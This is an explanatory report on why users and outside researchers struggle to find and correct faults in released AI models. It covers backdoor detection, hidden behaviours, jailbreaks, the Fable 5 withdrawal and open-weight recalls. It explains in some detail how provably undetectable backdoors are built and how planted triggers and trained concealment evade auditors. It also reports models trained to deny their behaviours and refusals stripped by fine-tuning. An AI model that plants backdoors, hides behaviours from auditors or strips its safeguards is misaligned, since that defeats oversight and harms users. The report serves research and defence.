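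Even a large group of users can also be slow to find faults. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They covered seven and a half years and 15 versions, and searched old copies of the code to find when each vulnerability first appeared. Of the 140, 87 (62%) had been there since the first version they studied.

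Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, which suggests that the software was getting safer. But half of those eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. According to a statistical model fitted to the reports, outsiders and developers together had found about 68% of the old vulnerabilities by the end of the period, which would leave around 40 still in the code.

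Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were searching, how skilled they were or how long they spent, so reports may have fallen partly because fewer people were looking. They also chose OpenBSD as a favourable case. In an earlier study, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people go on finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate for years. But in a later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and concluded that both had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer than old code.

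This slow improvement will be harder to repeat with AI models. In OpenBSD, 61% of the lines in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since the first. Two and a half years after releasing a model, an AI developer will usually have replaced it several times. Each new model has different weights, so outsiders have to check again for the old faults as well as look for new ones.

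### Faults that look like good answers

Outsiders mostly look for faults in a model by using it, because they can't find them by reading its weights. A programmer who opens the faulty OpenSSL file can see that a check is missing, but a pharmacist who downloaded all of a model's weights would still have to ask it a question in Tamil to learn which dose it would give in that language.

Users may also dismiss a single bad answer as chance. Suppose a model gets a certain question wrong once in 200 tries. A user who notices the mistake and asks three more times has a 98.5% chance of getting three correct answers, and will probably decide the mistake was a fluke. Changes in the failure rate are even harder to notice. If an update doubles the rate from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 requests to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Nobody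 does this in an ordinary week's work, but an organised group could by pooling its members' results.

People also ask questions because they don't know the answer. A programmer can run the code that a model writes and see it crash, but a parent who asks for a dose has nothing to compare the answer with. If each person who meets a fault has a probability r of recognising it, the chance that at least one of n people does so is

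1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r, the chance that any one user spots the fault, is 1%, then 300 users have a 95% chance of finding it between them. If r is one in 100,000, the same 300 users have a 0.3% chance, and if r is zero, no number of users will find it. Raymond's contributors had a high r because only people who understood the software took part. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has far more people who could spot a fault, but most of them share the same gap in their knowledge of medicine.

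Even experts cannot detect some faults from a single answer. Suppose a model advises women to ask for salaries 5% lower than it suggests to men with identical records. Each answer looks reasonable, so a million users could each read one without noticing the fault. An outside researcher could find it in an afternoon by submitting the same career history under different names, but only after thinking to compare the answers.

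Users may also like a fault, as they did when OpenAI tried out its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. When a model praises a user's weak business plan, that user is in the best position to complain, but the praise pleases them.

### Faults that someone wants to keep

Raymond assumed that people who find a bug want it fixed, but people who want to exploit a bug have a reason to keep it secret. Maillart and colleagues worry that security researchers may sell flaws on the black market instead of reporting them, and they recommend making reports quicker and payment more certain. Ozment and Schechter also mention a black market and several organisations that openly buy undisclosed vulnerabilities.

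The same incentive applies to AI models. Someone who discovers a jailbreak that produces working attack software can use or sell it, but loses that advantage once the provider hears of it. Public reports are therefore a particularly poor guide to what the most dangerous users have found, as OpenAI's staff recognised when they looked for misuse of GPT-2.

Honest people may still find the same fault, and they probably found Heartbleed before attackers did. Durumeric and colleagues searched network traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks from before the bug was announced. Afterwards, attempts came from almost 700 sources, the first within a day. This is fairly reassuring about software, where many defenders search the same code as the attackers.

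The balance may be much worse for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. Few honest users have any reason to ask a chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and those who do risk losing their accounts for asking. A large share of the people who explore this behaviour may therefore keep quiet about what they find. The provider of a hosted model can search its logs for these people, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such logs.

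### Backdoors that no amount of use would reveal

A model's maker may deliberately hide a fault in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to decide whether to approve loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's decision when an input contains a secret signal. The company then sells customers a service that adds the signal by altering the last few digits of the amount they ask for, and the bank approves their loans.

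The researchers proved that some backdoors of this kind are impossible to detect in practice. Their proof for observers who can only put questions to the model uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can verify with a public key. The attacker takes an ordinary classifier h and adds a signature checker, which treats part of each input x as a message m and the rest as a possible signature σ:

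- if σ is a valid signature of m, the model gives the answer the attacker wants;
- otherwise, it gives h(x), the ordinary answer.

A customer's application almost never contains a valid signature by accident. If a random input passes the check once in 2¹²⁸ tries, a common level of security in cryptography, users making a billion queries a day would need about 10²⁷ years to make that many tries. A cleverer search doesn't help, because anyone who could find such an input efficiently could also forge signatures. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications can't produce a new one.

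This proof covers any classifier. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An expert who examined the model's internals might still notice the signature checker, since the construction isn't designed to hide it.

The second proof covers observers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. The main example is a network with a single hidden layer, which makes its decision by adding up cosines:

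h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The training method picks the numbers gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer rigs the source of the random numbers but otherwise follows this method exactly. The trainer holds a secret key k for which every product gᵢ · k is close to one half, plus or minus a whole number. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and the model approves an application it would have refused.

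The rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone without the key. Telling them apart would mean solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve. The researchers give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer. That construction relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature-based one, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key.

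The result doesn't show that any chatbot on the market contains a backdoor. The proof for observers who can see everything doesn't cover today's large language models, whose developers adjust all of the layers during long training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers would survive such training, but they show that the signature-based kind can survive further training. The proofs also concern deliberate sabotage, not accidental faults that nobody has tried to hide.

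Even so, the result rules out any guarantee that enough outsiders will eventually find every fault in a model. Testers before release have no better chance than users of finding a valid signature by accident. The remedies the researchers discuss don't depend on detection. A customer could demand proof that the company ran the agreed training method with honestly random numbers, but such proofs are expensive and don't work well when the customer is also paying for the company's expertise. The customer could also add a little random noise to each input and average the answers, which cancels small secret changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

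### Looking for hidden behaviour

Existing backdoors in language models are cruder than this, and researchers can sometimes find them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes attacks in which a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, slant its opinions or write code with security holes. The trigger may be a word, but it can also be a writing style or a type of sentence that users could use without knowing it is a trigger.

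Repeating a question is a bad way to find such triggers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six open-weight models with planted backdoors. Asking the same question repeatedly exposed the backdoor in only one of 120 combinations of question and model. Feeding each answer back to the model as the next question exposed backdoors in five of the six models, probably because the models drifted into unusual text.

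Access to the weights gives outsiders more options, but some obvious methods still fail. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested whether someone with the weights but not the training data could detect a backdoor. Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to build a trigger never recovered the real one. They produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead, so an investigator might have reported the wrong fault. Another method tried a list of candidate phrases and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but it can succeed only if the right phrase is on the list.

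Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. A calculation on the weights picked out a word or word fragment from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. This is a partial exception to the rule that nobody can read weights as they read code. However, the two models were small by current standards, and the method stopped working when the attacker trained the model to evade it. According to *BackFlush* (2026), most existing detectors rely on the trigger being narrow and explicit, and do badly when the signal lies in the meaning of a text.

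A model can hide a behaviour without a secret trigger. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of worrying behaviour, such as deferring to users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to admit it when asked. They then gave an automated investigator various tools, and the most useful ones had other AI models write a wide variety of questions. This is close to Raymond's idea that people should look in different places. The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from made-up documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from example conversations, and extra training against detection made the behaviour even harder to find.

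In all these experiments, the researchers had planted the fault themselves, so they knew there was something to find. Someone who downloads a model from the internet doesn't know whether it has a fault, and a failed search may mean either that the model is clean or that the method was wrong for it. The successful searches also came from specialists with purpose-built tools, so a hundred such specialists would be more useful here than a hundred million people chatting with the model.

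### Which faults people bother to report

Even when users recognise faults, they report some more often than others. For example, a chatbot that people use 100 million times a week might have two faults. It sometimes ends business emails in pirate slang, and it gives an adult dose of paracetamol whenever a parent asks in Tamil how much to give a child. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Pirate slang | Wrong dose |
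|---|---|---|
| Times the fault occurs in a week | 100,000 | 200 |
| Share of those cases in which the user recognises it | 50% | 5% |
| Share of recognised cases that the user reports | 2% | 10% |
| Expected reports in a week | 1,000 | 1 |

The expected number of reports is the product of the first three rows. The pirate slang is common, obvious and funny, so it brings in 1,000 reports even though most people who see it delete the line. The wrong dose brings in one, although users who recognise it are five times as likely to report it. If one wrong dose in 20 puts a child in hospital, ten children a week end up there. A developer who ranks faults by the number of complaints will still fix the slang first.

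The single report might not arrive. If each of the week's 200 cases has a 0.5% chance of leading to a report, there is a 37% chance that the week passes with none. Publicity widens the gap, because people who read about the pirate emails will try to produce their own and post the results.

The developer could correct for this by dividing the number of reports by the share of cases that people report, which is 1% for the slang and 0.5% for the dose. But the developer can't learn either share from the reports, because they omit the cases nobody mentioned. Somebody has to check a well-chosen sample of answers, whether or not anyone complained. The wrong dose appears in only one of every 500,000 conversations, so by the rule of three a random sample would need about 1.5 million conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one case. A pharmacist who reads Tamil could have found the fault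 before release by asking one question.

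## Can a released model still be corrected?

Suppose someone at the provider reads the pharmacist's report about the Tamil dose. If the model is hosted, the provider can change its instructions, add a filter, go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or withdraw it. These options run roughly from the shallowest repair to the most drastic. The choice affects how much of the fault goes away and what else breaks.

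### What a provider can change

The quickest repair is to add a line to the system prompt. The provider could instruct the model to ask for a child's weight and refer parents to a pharmacist, and the line would apply to every new conversation that uses that prompt. But the model's weights stay the same, so a parent who words the question differently may still get the adult dose. A clinic that built its own app through the API writes its own system prompt, so it wouldn't get the new line. Even a harmless-looking instruction can do damage, as Anthropic found with the word limit it gave Claude Code.

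Filters work outside the main model. Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. When one is triggered in Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. A filter can block a dangerous answer, but it can't replace a wrong dose with the right one unless the provider has another model that gives it.

Filters also block harmless requests, and even a low error rate can affect many of them. Suppose a coding tool gets 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks will be harmless.

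Providers can narrow a filter after release, but it takes time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and switched users to a weaker model. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts, produced new training examples and retrained the filter. The update, announced on 7 August, cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Until then, people asking about a blood test had often been switched to the weaker model. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

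Going back to an earlier version works well when the fault is new, as it was with the sycophantic GPT-4o. It probably wouldn't fix the Tamil dose error, because the earlier model is unlikely to have been any better at Tamil. Users also lose the newer version's improvements and get the older version's faults back.

Retraining can change how the model itself answers the question, so it is the only one of these repairs likely to produce the right dose in every product built on the model. But retraining is slow, and the new version needs testing again and may behave differently on tasks unrelated to the fault. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its coding answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A person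 would hardly notice these marks, but they would break a program that ran the answers automatically.

Providers often let customers stay on a specific dated version of a model so that its behavior doesn't change unexpectedly. Those customers don't get a fix until they switch versions, so even a hosted model can keep giving the wrong dose in some products after its provider has corrected it.

A provider can also change a hosted model's behaviour without telling the user. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's description of hidden limits on using Fable 5 to develop competing models. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations or apply a small amount of extra training. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The same techniques could quietly repair a fault, but outsiders who don't know about the change can't check the repair or tell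 why an earlier result no longer holds.

### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Withdrawal removes the fault along with everything else the model does. In June 2026 the US government brought about the best-documented withdrawal so far.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets past all the safeguards. AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic warned that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to spot attacks.

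US officials knew about the release in advance. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Axios' source, also close to the company, said only that officials had been told several times and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

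Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

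Anthropic has confirmed that the government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' report. It is less clear how much Jassy's call mattered. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised the matter.

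Accounts differ on what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. and was given 90 minutes to take the model down because of a national security threat, with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Reuters.

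The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement covered Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, and it applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's employees. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

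Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that repeatedly sent Fable 5 a greeting. The model answered just before 9:58 p.m., but at 9:59 the script got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had removed Fable 5 from use worldwide less than five hours after receiving the order.

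Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly 19 days. Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. In *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to impose the licence requirement again.

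### Was the order excessive?

How much the jailbreak mattered depends largely on what it gave an attacker that was not already available elsewhere. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. A company source told Reuters that the vulnerabilities were already known and patched.

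Anthropic ran those comparisons while trying to get its product back, so outside opinion matters. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had read the Amazon report, which Anthropic shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions software defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking for the order to be reversed. The signatories claimed that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's summary. They also argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). More than 40 people had signed by Sunday evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles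 cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150 two days later.

Officials thought Anthropic was too sure of itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. This argument has some force, because on Friday morning nobody could know how much further the technique might go, and a security team had found it in only two days in a model that Anthropic itself had called dangerous without safeguards. A pause of a day or two while engineers investigated would have been easy to defend.

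The order was a poor way to get that pause. A rule against access by foreign nationals doesn't stop an American criminal from using the same jailbreak. The order closed that gap only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how people use a hosted model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Kessler acknowledged to the House committee that there had been no interagency review, but argued that none was required.

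Some critics of the order want stronger rules. Anthropic had already called for some, and it objected that the order did not follow a transparent process set out in law. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a commentary in the style of *The Batch* that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, questions whether intervening was wise and asks that any such process at least be predictable. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. If both sides had agreed on a scale before June, they might have avoided arguing under a 90-minute deadline.

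### What Amazon found, and what users lost

Amazon, a downstream user of Fable 5, found a gap within two days that thousands of hours of red teaming had not closed. But Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, one of the world's largest cloud providers and an early partner in the restricted Mythos programme. It has its own security researchers, and its chief executive can reach the treasury secretary directly. A small software firm that found the same gap would have had to persuade Anthropic through ordinary channels. The case is good evidence for scrutiny by a few expert customers but offers little evidence about other users.

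The episode also does little to show that the earlier testers failed. They were looking mainly for universal jailbreaks, and nobody had found one by the time the model returned. Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached into a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the filter blocks as a precaution. By that account, the technique got past some of the precautionary blocking, but the safeguards against more harmful requests held.

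The recall gave engineers time to train a filter but did not itself fix anything. In the meantime, everyone who used the model lost access to it, including people who used it for harmless tasks such as spreadsheets. Firms that had built Fable 5 into their own software had to find each place where a program called it. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), some systems adopt the newest model automatically, so a company might depend on Fable 5 without having decided to. The disruption would have been far worse after a year than after three days, which is a reason to look hardest for serious faults in the first days of a release.

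Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding, and after the model returned, some users complained that it had got worse. Two months later, in September, the company relaxed the restrictions with Fable 5.1, which may identify software vulnerabilities but still may not write code to exploit them. Users can therefore get much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get in June. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* predicts that the cybersecurity filter will intervene about 60% less often in an average Claude Code session than before.

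### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic says the models that could reproduce the Amazon results included Kimi K2.7, from a family of Chinese models that SC Media describes as open-source. A letter from Lutnick on 12 June could not have withdrawn Kimi, because people who had downloaded the weights would still have had them.

Developers have tried to take back published weights without much success. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then the model had spread too widely to recall. There were strong grounds for recalling Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the model's training data included images of child sexual abuse, and recommended that people stop distributing versions without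 added safety measures. Runway, which had published the weights, deleted its copy in August 2024, but volunteers put the same model back online under another account.

Further training can undo a model's learned refusals. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. People can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that training on ordinary, harmless examples made models somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests. For example, doctors who retrained a model on Tamil medical texts to correct its dosage advice might weaken its safeguards without noticing.

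When a developer publishes a corrected version, it reaches only the people who install it. This happened with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. A model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, users found that llama.cpp was splitting text differently from the way the model had learned. Volunteers fixed the program within about two weeks, but the fix also needed information that was missing from the model files people had already converted for it. Somebody had to convert each model again, and users had to download the new file. Anyone who kept the old file got a warning that quality would suffer, but could still use it.

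Derivative models make a released model harder to correct. People retrain a published model for their own purposes and publish the result, and others retrain that. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these family trees across about 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that documentation tends to get shorter from parent to child, and that licences often change in ways the parent's licence forbids. Their study didn't follow repairs, but if licence terms get lost between parent and child, safety notices probably do too. Correcting the parent also doesn't change its descendants, because each has its own weights, so somebody has to repeat the retraining for each one.

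Owners of websites patched Heartbleed unevenly, and corrections to released models will probably spread less well. A website's owner could install the corrected OpenSSL and keep the rest of the site, but someone who has retrained a released model may have to redo months of work to adopt a corrected version of the original. They may reasonably decide that the old fault is easier to live with.

### Repairs without permission

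Open weights let people correct a model without waiting for its developer. In March 2024 Daniel Han of Unsloth, a small company that makes software for retraining models, reported eight bugs in the code people were using to run and retrain Google's Gemma. Some involved numerical precision, and others involved the markers for the start of a text. Maintainers of the affected software adopted fixes. In January 2025 Unsloth found that Microsoft had released Phi-4 with the wrong marker for the end of an answer and a fault in the chat template, the fixed pattern that separates a user's words from the model's. Microsoft adopted the corrections, and the repaired version scored higher on a public leaderboard than the original.

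Outsiders are well placed to fix faults like these because the faults are in short, readable files next to the weights. The template must match the one used in training, so there is a right answer, and a programmer can check a repair by comparing outputs before and after. The work needs no patient data and very little computing power. Nobody benefits from keeping the fault, and one person's correction helps everyone who installs it. These are close to the conditions Raymond described for Linux.

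If a released model gives the wrong dose of a medicine when asked in Tamil, the error is hard to correct. It comes from somewhere among the model's billions of parameters, and fixing it takes reliable medical examples, people who can judge the answers, and tests to check that the fix hasn't changed anything else.

Outsiders have made such repairs too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and users found that it avoided or slanted answers on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The next month the search company Perplexity published a retrained version, R1 1776. Its staff had worked with experts to identify about 300 such subjects, and trained the model on about 40,000 prompts. DeepSeek was unlikely to make that correction, so without open weights users would have had to put up with the fault or choose another model. But open weights also let outsiders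 damage a model. The *BadLlama* researchers did much the same thing as Perplexity when they trained a model to answer questions its developer had taught it to avoid.

### Training for misuse before release

If anyone can retrain a published model, a developer learns little about how dangerous it could become by testing it only as released. OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman delayed the launch to run more safety tests, explaining that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out.

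OpenAI then modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions. They compared the results with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High level of danger in both fields.

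Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have been a little better at biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to substantially expand what people could do with such models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025.

This test is weak because it measures what one attacker can do at one time, while the weights stay available permanently. Someone with better training methods or tools in 2028 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI's staff could in 2025, and OpenAI will be unable to tighten the safeguards on copies already released. The test also compares each model with those already published, so if each developer adds only a little to what is available, every release can pass while the total danger keeps growing.

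Another approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models' unrelated abilities didn't suffer, and they stayed poor at the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had failed much sooner. But the models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, so an attacker with a good search tool would have less need to retrain the model.

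## What do outside researchers need in order to find and report faults?

Volunteers could repair Gemma and Phi-4 because the faults were in files that anyone could open. People who study a hosted model usually can't open its files. They send it questions under the provider's terms, and the provider decides what to do with their findings. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists six things that outsiders need for their scrutiny to work, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise.

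### Six requirements

A tester who only runs a fixed list of checks can be fooled by a product built to pass that list. Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and found that one model emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The engineers showed what Anderljung and colleagues call a searching attitude. Anderljung and colleagues want outsiders to behave more like scientists than auditors, and suggest having several teams test the same AI model and rewarding those that find flaws.

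Enron's auditors failed to report the company's fraud partly because they weren't independent of its managers. In 2000, their firm, Arthur Andersen, earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for the audit. To avoid the same problem, an AI developer has to give up some control over who examines its model, how they are paid, what they may ask, what access they get and who hears the results.

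Someone who tests a public chatbot with their own account and money is fairly independent, but people who join a bounty programme give up some of that independence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), everyone in Anthropic's private bounty signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered all prompts, answers and findings. Secrecy makes sense for a jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon, but if a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a children's medicine, it would stop the finder from warning parents. Google lets researchers choose when to publish but expects advance notice.

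Epic's sepsis model received far too little scrutiny for the risk it posed. Anderljung and colleagues want scrutiny to increase with a model's abilities and novelty, the stakes of the decisions it affects and the number of people involved. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's model, yet the Michigan study did not appear until about three years after the model's release. AI companies now offer large rewards for faults related to biological weapons, including up to $35,000 from Anthropic for a new universal jailbreak. These rewards fit the severity of the risk, but none of the bounties the Future of Life Institute compares seems to cover a model that gives the wrong dose for a medicine, even if many families receive that answer.

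Outsiders also need time and money. A rushed certification contributed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the most capable models are deployed. SecureBio got four business days with GPT-6 Astra. After release, researchers no longer face that deadline, but they still have to pay to use the models. Anthropic usually gives the researchers it approves $1,000 in credit, and OpenAI gives up to $1,000. If a question costs two cents, $1,000 buys 50,000 questions, which gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs 0.006% of the time. If a long task for an agent costs $5, it buys 200 runs, and the researcher will probably miss any fault that occurs in much less than 1.5% of runs.

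No single team has all the expertise needed to assess a general-purpose model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, in which participants looked for faults in OLMo, an open model. The judges could assess a report about bad legal advice because they had legal experts to consult. Most participants were hackers who looked for similar things, and the judges doubt that they could have handled every report from a more varied group.

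### What each kind of access allows

A researcher who can only ask a model questions can expose biased salary advice by comparing answers, but can't tell whether the bias comes from the model, a filter or the system prompt. Anderljung and colleagues also want researchers to see the probability that the model gives each possible next word, which a chat window doesn't show. Jones and colleagues used such probabilities to estimate how close a model had come to giving a bad answer.

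A fixed version of the model lets a second researcher repeat the first one's test. If the provider may have changed the model between tests, neither researcher can tell whether a different result comes from the change or from chance. Providers also retire fixed versions of hosted models. OpenAI scheduled one version of GPT-4.1 nano to shut down in October 2026, after which outsiders will be unable to check old findings about it.

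Some faults come from how people built or introduced a system, and researchers would not find them by examining its answers or weights. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried a method that includes interviews with everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects. They used it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They report early evidence that the method finds problems specific to each system, but reviewers can use it only where the organisation gives them access.

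Researchers who have a model's weights can run a copy that never changes, study its internal calculations and retrain it. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't cut off their access. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models whose weights it had downloaded. When CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

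CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, so DeepSeek couldn't limit it to four days or ask to see the report first. CAISI belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival, which is a good reason for others to check its results. Anyone with enough computing power can do so. But the findings may not hold for DeepSeek's own app, which can add filters.

The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral, a French developer, failing overall grades in its safety index. Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-source efforts. Mistral has a point about access, since the institute itself recognises that open weights give researchers "de facto deep access", while Anthropic and OpenAI reserve deeper access for a few chosen testers. But the institute found that neither DeepSeek nor Mistral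 had a public bounty or a dedicated fund for outside safety research, so anyone who studies their models has to find funding elsewhere.

### Records that only the provider holds

A model's weights don't show how people use it. The provider of a hosted model can see how many people ask about children's medicine in Tamil, how often a filter blocks an answer, which accounts it has closed and which companies' products send requests to the model, but outsiders have no comparable record.

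Even the provider has only some of the relevant information. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the company that hosts a model, the company that builds an application on it, the people who use the application and the people it affects. If a clinic uses a health app built on a hosted model, the host can see the requests and the app's maker can see which features people use, but the clinic may be the only one that knows a child received the wrong dose. Finding out how often bad answers lead to harm would require records from all of them.

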